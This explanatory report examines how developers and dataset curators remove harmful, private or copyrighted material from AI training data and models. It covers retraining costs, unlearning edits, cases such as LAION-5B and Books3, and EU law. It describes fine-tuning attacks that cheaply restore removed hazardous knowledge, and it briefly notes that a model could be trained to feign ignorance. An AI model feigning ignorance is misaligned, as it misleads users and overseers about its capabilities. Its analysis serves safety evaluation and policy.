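Retraining costs much more for companies with the most advanced models. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, the research group whose database Poleg uses, found that the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

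But retraining a model costs less than developing it did. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, most of which a developer wouldn't have to repeat to leave out some documents. The final runs took about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI, and much of their work would also carry over.

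Developers argue that retraining is impractical, and for one request it plainly is. If a run costs $300 million, handling 1,000 requests in a single run would still cost $300,000 per request. The other methods would also be expensive at this scale. SGTM's 5% penalty would be $15 million, and a filter that used 0.83% of the compute would cost $2.5 million, though the filter's share should be smaller for a larger model.

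### Waiting for the next model

If the developer is going to train a new model anyway, removing 1,000 people's pages from the training data adds only the work of finding and deleting them. A program can search for names and addresses without using a classifier, and one pass through the data can cover every request. Filtering is then cheaper than editing and testing 1,000 models separately, and it is cheaper even when there are only a few requests.

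Batching removal requests until the next training run mainly burdens the people waiting. If requests arrive evenly and the developer trains a new model every six months, the average wait is three months, plus the time to train and release the model. Until then, the old model still contains their data. The developer could edit the old model or add an output filter in the meantime, and could reasonably test a temporary edit less thoroughly than a permanent one.

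Saving up deletion requests for the next model works only if that model is trained from scratch, and Apertus 1.5 was not. A new model trained from scratch each year can therefore do more to fulfill a deletion request than several updates to an old one.

A developer could instead combine all 1,000 requests in a single edit and test the result once. This option uses by far the least compute, well under 1% of a full run even if the edit needs ten times as much text. But in the MUSE experiments, larger removals did more damage to the model's other knowledge.

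### The price of lasting removal

An edit that costs a dollar may not last long, because undoing it is also cheap. At the prices above, anyone can rent the processors for EleutherAI's whole attack for $50 to $100, and only one person has to undo an edit and publish the result.

Editing gets close to the resistance of filtering when the developer also distils the edited model, but distillation takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues estimate that UNDO, at its most resistant setting, takes 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. They measured compute in training steps and stopped once the new model reached 95% of the edited model's performance on the material it was meant to keep. But at each step, the edited model also has to process the text to supply the predictions. That adds about two operations per weight to the usual six, so 60% to 80% of the steps comes to roughly 80% to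 107% of the operations, which could eliminate the saving.

UNDO gave less protection at settings that used less compute. When the task was to remove Korean, protection rose roughly in line with compute, so no low-compute setting provided most of the benefit.

Lee and colleagues also count labelling as a saving, since UNDO needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to label everything. But a program does nearly all of a filter's labelling. EleutherAI trained its classifier on about 0.05% as many documents as it had to filter, and the 0.83% already includes labelling the rest by machine. The stronger case for distillation is that developers who were going to distil their models anyway pay little extra.

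Editing is therefore the cheaper option when it only has to change a model's outputs, for example on a hosted service where users can't access the weights. If an open-weight model should still lack knowledge of a subject after release, filtering before training adds at most a few per cent to the computation required, while waiting until after training to remove the knowledge requires something close to a second training run.

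### Who pays

Whoever runs a filter pays for it, but others can share the benefit. If a curator uses 2.6 × 10^20 operations to filter a dataset and ten developers each train a model like EleutherAI's on it, the filtering, divided among them, adds less than 0.1% to the compute for each training run. The curator may not recover the money it spent, especially if it gives the dataset away. Any filtering mistakes also affect everyone who uses the dataset. If the filter removed harmless papers on vaccines along with hazardous ones, a firm building a medical assistant would have to go back to the unfiltered data and pay for its own filter.

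Edits are harder to share. If the same ten developers trained on unfiltered data, each would have to edit its own model. They could all use the same forget set, as Zhu and colleagues and EleutherAI both did with the WMDP papers, but they might need different settings, since a method that works well on one model can badly damage another. Each developer would also have to repeat the search for settings and the tests for its next model. A company that releases three sizes of model twice a year would need six tuned and tested edits a year for each subject it wanted to remove.

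With open weights, the developer can make the edit once and publish the new version, but it can't force anyone to switch. To switch, a deployer that has fine-tuned the old version has to download the new one, fine-tune it again and retest its product, all at its own expense. If the deployer edits its own copy instead, it keeps its fine-tuning but has to build a forget set and check the result.

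## What happened when dataset curators withdrew material

Curators have sometimes withdrawn all or part of a dataset after others had trained models on it. The best-known cases involve child abuse images, pirated books and news articles.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. LAION, a German non-profit whose datasets were used for Stable Diffusion, built the list from Common Crawl and filtered it for illegal images before publishing it. On 19 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that the list still included links to child sexual abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected instances, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

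LAION took the dataset down, but it could only urge everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. Stanford Internet Observatory notes in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that open datasets like this are hard to clean or to stop from spreading because no central authority hosts the images.

Cleaning the list took eight months, and LAION (2024) describes how it did this without opening any of the suspect images. In early 2023 it had computed a hash of every image to stop anyone from slipping altered pictures into the dataset. For the cleaning, two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and the Stanford researcher David Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared the lists and found 2,236 matches, or about one link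 in 2.6 million.

LAION calls this figure an upper bound because many of the matching links were probably dead. But it is an upper bound only for material that these organisations already knew about. The hashes LAION used also change if someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so LAION could have missed slightly altered copies.

Publishing the removed links would have given anyone a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore also dropped about 65 million other pairs that had suspicious captions and that a classifier rated as very likely to be unsafe. Anyone with the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the difference, without learning which few thousand links were illegal. LAION released the new version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It asked laboratories to switch to it, but did not ask them to change or withdraw models already trained on the old one.

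The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early, lightly filtered version that was popular for making explicit pictures. Runway, which had worked on the model with Stability AI, left it on Hugging Face until the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway describes the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. A Berkeley researcher had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available, which may have prompted the removal.

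Other people had already copied the weights, and Hugging Face still hosts re-uploads. One of them, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, is described by its uploader as an archive of the version Runway took down. A case study by the child safety group Thorn, published by the Partnership on AI in November 2024, found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular choice in dark web communities for making abuse images.

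According to Thorn, a model can also produce abuse images by combining what it learned from sexual images of adults and ordinary photographs of children, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on both. Deleting 2,236 links would leave both kinds of image in the training data. LAION released a stricter version of the new dataset that removes most sexual images (176 million pairs), which should do more to prevent this. Neither version affects offenders who already have the old weights, some of whom fine-tune them on abuse images.

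### Books3 and the Pile

At the end of 2020, EleutherAI published the Pile, a collection of 22 text datasets totalling about 825 gigabytes. One of them, Books3, contained the text of nearly 200,000 books that the programmer Shawn Presser had taken from a piracy site. He wanted independent developers to have the kind of book data he believed OpenAI was using.

In the summer of 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, sent takedown notices over Books3. The Eye, the archive that hosted the dataset, removed it. Hugging Face later disabled its own Books3 page, citing reports of copyright infringement. Other users uploaded copies of the Pile without Books3, but complete copies kept circulating through file-sharing networks.

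By then, developers had been training models on the books for more than two years. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in August 2023 that developers had used them to train Meta's first Llama model, EleutherAI's GPT-J and BloombergGPT, a model for financial text. Bloomberg said it would leave Books3 out of future versions, but this did not change the existing model.

EleutherAI had both curated the Pile and trained GPT-J on it, so it didn't need to identify another developer or ask one to act. Even so, GPT-J and EleutherAI's later Pythia models, also trained on the Pile, stayed available for download. The takedown notices concerned copies of the books, so a host could comply by deleting a file.

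Meta named Books3 as a source of training data in its paper on the first Llama. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, it said only that the training data came from publicly available sources. An author could not tell from the Llama 2 paper whether Meta had stopped using Books3.

### Common Crawl

Both LAION-5B and the Pile drew on Common Crawl, so a publisher that has its articles removed from that archive could in principle keep them out of many later datasets. The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023. That November, Times spokesperson Charlie Stadtlander told Business Insider that Common Crawl had complied.

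Two years later Reisner found many Times articles still in the archives. Stadtlander then said the newspaper understood that Common Crawl had deleted "the majority of the Times's content" and was still working on the rest, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. The Danish Rights Alliance, which had also asked for removals, showed Reisner documents describing a similar exchange.

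Reisner's article, published in *The Atlantic* on 4 November 2025, says that companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon trained on the archive and obtained paywalled articles through it. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, Reisner writes that the foundation "appears to be lying to publishers" and masking what its archives contain. He reports that the search tool on Common Crawl's website showed no captures of the Times's site for crawls that did include its articles. He also quotes the executive director, Rich Skrenta, as saying that the archive's file format was meant to be immutable.

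Skrenta replied on Common Crawl's blog that the accusation of lying was untrue and that the article misrepresented how the organisation works. Common Crawl said it responded to every request and made the changes "to the extent technically possible". This doesn't settle whether the material was removed, because if nobody can alter the archive files, very little may be technically possible.

Outsiders can check whether a publisher's pages were removed, since the archive is public. They have to download the files for a given crawl and look for the pages, as Reisner did, because hiding a site from the search tool does not delete it from the files. In any dataset, a page missing from the search index may still be in the files.

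Common Crawl's *October/November 2025 Newsletter* (2025), published the day before Reisner's article, lists an opt-out registry. Developers can also filter their own copies without waiting for the archive to change, as the Apertus team did. But deleting every Times article from Common Crawl in July 2023 would not have changed models trained on earlier downloads, and none of the companies Reisner named has announced changing a model because of a removal from the archive.

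### Who has a copy

A curator that gives data away seldom learns who trained on it. Much of what is known about LAION's users comes from the developers themselves. For example, PetaPixel reports that Google confirmed using LAION data for the first version of its image generator, Imagen. LAION now asks people who download Re-LAION-5B for their affiliation and their agreement to its terms. It can then contact these people if it has to withdraw something again, but its list won't include anyone who gets the data from someone else, and it won't show which models the people on it trained.

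Curators also have little control over how people use their datasets. LAION strongly advises against using Re-LAION-5B in industry or to create products, but it releases the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

These cases are well known because journalists and campaigners pursued them, and Reisner reported on two of the three. They show that withdrawing material can leave trained models untouched, but not how often it does. If a curator removed one person's page and a developer dropped a model as a result, both without announcing it, there would be no public record. All three datasets were also open to inspection, whereas outsiders may never hear about it if a company finds illegal images in a private dataset and retrains.

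Runway's case is also weak evidence about what makes a developer act. Runway withdrew an outdated model after bad publicity and a direct question from a researcher, and gave routine maintenance as the reason. A company earning money from a current model would lose much more by withdrawing it.

### Is the curator liable for copying?

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION over one of his pictures. His case tests whether a curator infringes copyright by making a dataset, whatever others later do with it.

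LAION's dataset contains links and no images, but LAION had to copy the images to make it. According to the court's press release, published in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION took image addresses and descriptions from an existing American dataset and downloaded the images. Software then checked whether each image matched its description, and LAION kept only the addresses and descriptions of images that did. In the second half of 2021, this process downloaded a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website, whose terms barred automated programs.

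German law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information such as patterns and trends. Section 44b of the Copyright Act lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the owner has reserved the right, and for online works that reservation must be machine-readable. Section 60d covers scientific research by non-commercial organisations, and owners can't opt out of it.

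The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. It held that creating a dataset to give away is non-commercial even if companies later use it (Pesch, 2025, *The case of LAION*). The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025 and found that both exceptions applied.

The appeal court also found that the agency's ban on bots did not count as machine-readable, because software in 2021 could not reliably have understood it. The agency had written the ban in ordinary language and had not mentioned text and data mining, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. A similar ban might count today, since language models can read terms of use.

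Under this reasoning, a curator that qualifies as a research organisation can copy a picture even if its owner has properly opted out. A company that wants to train on the picture can't simply rely on the curator's exception, because it has to download the picture itself and needs a legal basis for that copy. A Munich court made a similar distinction in *GEMA v OpenAI*. According to the ruling's headnotes on Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's official legal database, section 44b covers copies made while preparing training data but not those made in training the model. For personal data, the EU's data protection board likewise considers that a scraper is not in principle responsible for what others do with the data.

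Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question is whether an exception justified it. He also stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, regardless of whether anyone had trained a model on it. According to Unternehmen-Heute's report of the hearing, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one image with one caption isn't data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining, since the comparison produces information about whether the two match.

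The case was still undecided in early December 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision, but that decision may not settle the dispute. The German exceptions implement an EU directive, and Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported after the hearing that the court was about to refer the case to the EU's top court. The German judges would then wait for its answer before ruling.

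Kneschke has asked only for an injunction against LAION. If he wins, an order to stop copying his photograph would not require the developers of Stable Diffusion or any other model to do anything.

### A dataset cleared in advance

A curator can avoid many copyright disputes by collecting only works that anyone may reuse. EleutherAI and a group of universities and companies did this for the Common Pile, released in June 2025. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and discussion forums. More than half of the text is computer code.

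The team accepted public domain works and works under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. This rules out the Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. Judging whether a licence was valid was harder, because people often repost works under licences they have no right to grant. The team therefore left out some sources labelled as open because it couldn't trust their origins.

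For web pages, a program searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. A notice may apply only to a photograph on the page, so the team manually checked the 1,000 flagged domains with the most text and kept 537. Checking every site on the web by hand would hardly be feasible, and the team accepts that some mislabelled works may remain.

To test the dataset, the researchers trained two models with 7 billion weights, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as Llama models of the same size trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. They did better on tests of academic knowledge and programming, and worse on some tests of common sense, perhaps because the dataset has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

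Those Llama models date from 2023, and developers now train on far more text, such as the 15 trillion tokens used for the first Apertus. For the longer Comma run, the researchers already had to repeat some sources many times. Competing with the latest models would probably require much more openly licensed text than anyone has collected.

An open licence gives permission to copy a work, but the work may still contain private or dangerous information. If the sports club published its website under a Creative Commons licence, the page about the member's illness could pass every licence check. The Common Pile also includes openly licensed biomedical papers from PubMed, which is where EleutherAI got the papers it used to attack its own filtered models.

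## What developers report, and what the EU AI Act asks of them

Anyone can inspect the Common Pile because its curators published it. Companies that train commercial models usually keep their data private, so outsiders depend on what the companies write about it. The main documents are model cards and system cards, which describe a model at release, research posts, and a public summary that EU law now requires.

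### OpenAI's filters

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In the model card, OpenAI reports that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, it reused filters from GPT-4o, a model it had released the year before.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, describes a second measure. OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets, so the model trained on only about half of their text. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, this removed about half of the facts that appeared in only one paper, but almost none of those repeated in ten.

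The researchers then fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and found that it still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. This tested the whole model, so it can't show how much the filter contributed. A commenter on *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, a forum discussion of the results, objected that OpenAI had not described how much effort went into the filter, how much data it removed or how sophisticated it was. The commenter had been studying data filtering but hadn't known that OpenAI used it for GPT-4o.

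OpenAI's later descriptions are also brief. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI mentions filtering to reduce personal information and classifiers to help keep out harmful content such as sexual material involving minors. OpenAI repeats the general wording about "rigorous filtering" in the GPT-5.6 card. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which mentions only personal information.

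Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical. In the card's overview, OpenAI emphasises measures that control the model's behaviour and access to it. It trained the model to resist attempts to get around its refusals, and to refuse more when a user is flagged as high risk. It also monitors what the model does and encrypts the stored weights. These measures depend on OpenAI running the model itself, so a company that publishes its weights can't rely on them.

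### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. As Moonshot increased this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

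According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot thinks some of this ability came from security-related text in mid-training, an intermediate stage that uses selected data. It attributes the rest to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

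Moonshot measured the effect of the removals by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code supplied by the model. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

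Moonshot's removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Its score still rose by 47.7 points over the previous model's, compared with the 57.2 points it would have risen without the removals. Moonshot therefore released the model with about five-sixths of the gain in hacking ability it would otherwise have had.

Several things probably kept the effect small. Writing an exploit draws on skills that a model also learns from ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it crashes, and Moonshot kept that training. The test also supplied the source code and a hint. EleutherAI's filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt contained the relevant abstract, so it isn't surprising that a filtered coding model could use the code and hint. K3.1 Pro also started from K3's weights, which already contained whatever K3 had learned about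 security.

According to Maier, Moonshot wanted only to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability. The company reports that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Constantin notes that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower, though it would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash without the removals. An attacker can therefore use DeepSeek's open model, which is slightly stronger at this kind of work, so the removals may protect potential victims less than the 9.5-point drop suggests.

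Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The same 9.5-point loss also affects those teams, because proving that a flaw is dangerous often means writing an exploit for it.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Shilov and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, write that leading developers increasingly filter pretraining data, and cite OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among others.

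In August 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by about a third, with little effect on harmless tasks. The unfiltered model was not far above chance, so it is hard to predict how filtering would affect a much more capable one. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, released a few months earlier, Anthropic described its filtering in general terms, listing deduplication and classification among its methods.

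Google's model card for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from 2025, describes filtering out child sexual abuse material at several stages of data preparation and using automated methods to remove certain personal information. Google also tested how much training text the Gemma 3 models could reproduce, and found no personal information in the memorised text. This is useful evidence about the finished models, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, it is unclear how much the filter contributed. Google's 2025 cards for the closed Gemini models list safety filtering as one of several processing steps.

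Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 says the company removed websites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal information, as well as known adult sites. Removing whole sites is easier than judging every page, but the sports club's site would probably pass because it contains little personal information in total.

| Released model | Material | Method | Amount removed | Reported effect |
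|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Harmful content, especially biosecurity | GPT-4o's filters, plus downsampling | About half of several biology datasets; not given for the filters | Not measured separately |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Personal information, illegal content, piracy sites | Filters, with keyword rules, hashes and classifiers as possible methods | Not given | Not given in the EU summary |
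| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, 2026) | Security-related data | Removal from mid-training and reinforcement learning | Not given | Exploit test score of 81.0%, compared with 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | Child abuse material, personal information | Automated filters | Not given | No personal information found in memorised text |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Unsafe, adult and personal material | Exclusion of whole websites | Not given | Not measured separately |

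In *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025, EleutherAI complained that some developers reported filtering for safety but none explained their methods, how much data they removed or precisely how filtering affected the model's abilities. Moonshot has since reported the effect on abilities for one model, but not the amount of data removed. EleutherAI suggests that companies keep quiet to protect themselves from competitors and copyright suits. Neither concern seems to prevent a company from publishing the percentage of documents it removed and the change in a test score. EleutherAI published both, and the forum commenter also thought companies could share far more without revealing trade secrets.

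None of the measures in the table changes the weights of a finished model. Researchers have published edited models, such as the version of Zephyr edited with RMU, but they made them to test the methods. A company could edit a commercial model without announcing it, and users would have trouble telling, because a developer can also make a model answer questions about a subject badly by filtering its training data or training it to feign ignorance.

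### The public summary of training content

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. Every provider must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. These duties also cover models released under open-source licences, which are exempt from some other documentation requirements unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

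The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the enforcement powers took effect and more than seven months after the model's release.

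OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared a day before the model went on the EU market. It gives data sizes in broad ranges: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Common Crawl is the only public dataset it names.

OpenAI collects web pages itself with a crawler called GPTBot, which it designed to obey robots.txt. It says the collection period ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but it announced GPTBot only in August 2023, so for most of that period website owners could not have named GPTBot in their robots.txt files. The Apertus team dealt with this problem by applying robots.txt files from 2025 to pages crawled since 2013. OpenAI says it applies opt-outs to public datasets where they are available for the sites listed, but it doesn't explain whether a new opt-out removes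 old pages from its own collection.

The Commission's July 2025 template calls for a list of the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. OpenAI lists kinds of source, such as academic repositories, government resources and community sites, but names no domains. Publishers therefore can't use the summary to check whether their sites are among the main sources, nor can curators use it to find out who used their data.

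In the field on removing illegal content, OpenAI reports screening measures that are "intended to avoid or remove" it and "may include" automated filters, keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. OpenAI doesn't specify which methods it used on which data. The method matters because hash matching, for example, can catch known images of child abuse but not new ones, as LAION's cleaning showed.

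The field also concerns only content that is illegal under EU law. Scientific papers that could help someone make a biological weapon are generally legal to publish, so a provider can complete the form without mentioning hazardous knowledge. Elsewhere in its summary, OpenAI describes filters that "reduce" personal information. The sports club member can't learn from this whether a filter would remove her name or only her email address. The Apertus team completed the same form but also published its filtering code, where she could check this.

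Synthetic data (text and images produced by AI models) could reintroduce material that developers have removed. OpenAI trained Astra partly on the output of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. If one of those models had memorised a page that OpenAI later dropped from its web data, it might reproduce parts of that page in the new training data. Developers therefore have to filter synthetic text too. The chance of any one page returning this way is probably small, but higher for a novel that appears many times in the data.

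According to OpenAI's summary, Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so OpenAI had a chance to leave out material that people had asked it to remove. The newest data dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before release. A request that arrived after OpenAI had prepared the data would have had to wait for an edit, an output filter or another model. The summary also covers all later releases of Astra. The only place on the form to report changes to the weights after training is an optional box for other information on data processing, so a provider that used unlearning could leave it out of the summary.

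### What signatories of the Code promise

Providers can use the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it, but Meta announced in 2025 that it would not. Meta still has to comply with the Act and must show this in some other way.

The copyright chapter covers both training data and model outputs. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs, not to bypass paywalls when crawling, and to exclude websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. OpenAI says it uses the US government's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which sites to exclude. Excluding the sites on a list like this could have kept the books in Books3 out of a crawl if the list had included the site they came from, but it would not have removed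 a copy of Books3 inside another dataset.

Signatories also promise proportionate safeguards against output that infringes copyright, and an output filter may be enough. The chapter doesn't require a provider to remove a book from a model already trained on it. An author who complains after release may therefore get only a filter, although courts can require more.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 operations. The larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below that threshold. Signatories whose models exceed it have to assess risks that include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, then choose suitable protections. The Code's examples of protections include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse.

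It leaves the choice to the provider but requires the protections to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the model is released. For a hosted model, an edit that attackers can undo only with access to the weights may be good enough. The same edit would be hard to justify for an open-weight model, because EleutherAI's attack on edited models took less than a day on two processors.

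### Copies that a developer cannot recall

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model in January, discovers in June that it contains too much knowledge about a dangerous subject, and publishes an edited version in July. Everyone who downloads the model after that gets the edited weights. Copies downloaded earlier don't change, and neither do the fine-tuned and compressed versions that people made from them. The developer doesn't know who has these copies and can't change them. People who want the dangerous knowledge have the most reason to keep the January version.

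Filtering before training avoids this because every copy lacks the same material. The timing matters much less with a hosted model, because the company can replace the weights on its own servers and every user gets the new version at once.

The UK's AI Security Institute describes the growing hacking abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. This lag lets open developers see how people misuse a closed model before they release one of similar ability. Moonshot's comparison with closed models that had been public for at least three months relies on the same idea. But developers have to filter data before training, so training takes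 up part of this shrinking warning period.

An open developer also has more reason to test its model by attacking it before release, because it can't fix the model afterward. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Moonshot compared versions of K3.1 Pro with and without the security data. If either company had found the result unacceptable, it could still have kept the weights private or trained the model again.

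Filtering also works only for material that the developer knows about before training. Moonshot's removals don't change the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation, and filtering can't help someone who discovers her details in an open-weight model after its release.

### When an editor becomes a provider

People who hold copies of a model can edit it. A company that makes hospital software, for example, might download Apertus and edit out a subject it considers dangerous. If this made the company a provider under the EU AI Act, it would have to publish a summary of the data it used and adopt a copyright policy, but only for the modification.

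In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission takes the view that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses the computing power spent on the modification:

compute for the modification > 1/3 × compute for the original training

If the company trains the whole model, the number of weights cancels out, as it did in the cost comparison:

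tokens for the modification > 1/3 × tokens for the original training

The first Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its threshold is 5 trillion. An RMU edit uses about 10 million tokens, or about 1/500,000 of that threshold, so the company does not become a provider by making the edit.

Sometimes a modifier can't work out the original compute. For example, NVIDIA offers Kimi K3 on its own platform but lists the amount of text used to train it as undisclosed. In such cases the guidelines replace the original compute with a fixed figure, which is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other. A third of the lower figure gives the stricter limit, about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so an edit with 10 million tokens would take at most 1.7 × 10^20 operations, about 1/200 of that limit. The real figure would be lower because K3 uses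 only some of its weights for each token.

The threshold spares small companies paperwork for minor changes and avoids discouraging a hospital supplier from making a model safer. But it also leaves the supplier with no duty under these rules to publish what it removed or how it tested the result. A customer told that the model has "unlearned" a subject has to get the evidence by contract or run its own tests.

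Someone who puts dangerous knowledge back into a model is also below the threshold. EleutherAI's attack used 300 million tokens, about 1/17,000 of the limit for Apertus. The compute threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that such a change significantly increased a model's risk. Criminal law may also apply to what the person does with the model. Ordinarily, though, the original developer remains the only provider, even though it has no control over the altered copy.

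At its strongest setting, UNDO, which partly erases an edited model to make removal more durable, took well over half the compute needed for retraining. If that share held for Apertus, a company that used UNDO on it at that setting would exceed the one-third limit and take on a provider's duties for its changes. A company would not take on those duties for a quick edit, even if others could easily undo it.

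## How privacy regulators divide responsibility

The EU AI Act gives the sports club member no way to have her page removed from a model. She has to rely on the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people object to some uses of their personal data and, in certain cases, have the data erased. The controller has to comply and be able to show that it has.

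The GDPR dates from 2016 and does not mention AI models. Regulators have therefore had to work out who the controller is when several organisations handle a page before a model is trained on it, and what erasing the page means after training. The EU's national regulators agree on common positions through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), although courts can overrule them.

### Scrapers, curators and developers

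The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover private organisations that scrape web pages to train models or train on pages someone else has scraped. The EDPB adopted a draft on 7 July, and the public consultation closed on 30 October. The text may still change, but major changes to its structure are unlikely, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week*, a commentary for privacy professionals.

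If a developer hires a firm to scrape pages on its documented instructions, the developer is generally the controller. The firm may be only a processor, which handles the data on the developer's behalf. If the developer instead uses an existing dataset, the developer and the scraper are each in principle the controller for their own part, and the scraper is not responsible for the re-use. Two organisations that plan a model and choose what to collect together share responsibility for both the scraping and the training, even if each does only one of these. Regulators look at who actually made the decisions, regardless of the contract's terms.

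Most of the public datasets described so far involve separate controllers. A company that trains on FineWeb can't answer the member's request by referring her to Hugging Face, because the company chose the dataset and needs its own legal basis for using it. Hugging Face isn't responsible for what the company's model produces. The member can write to both, but neither has to act on the other's behalf. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that erases data must tell everyone it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But a curator that lets anyone download its dataset seldom knows whom to tell.

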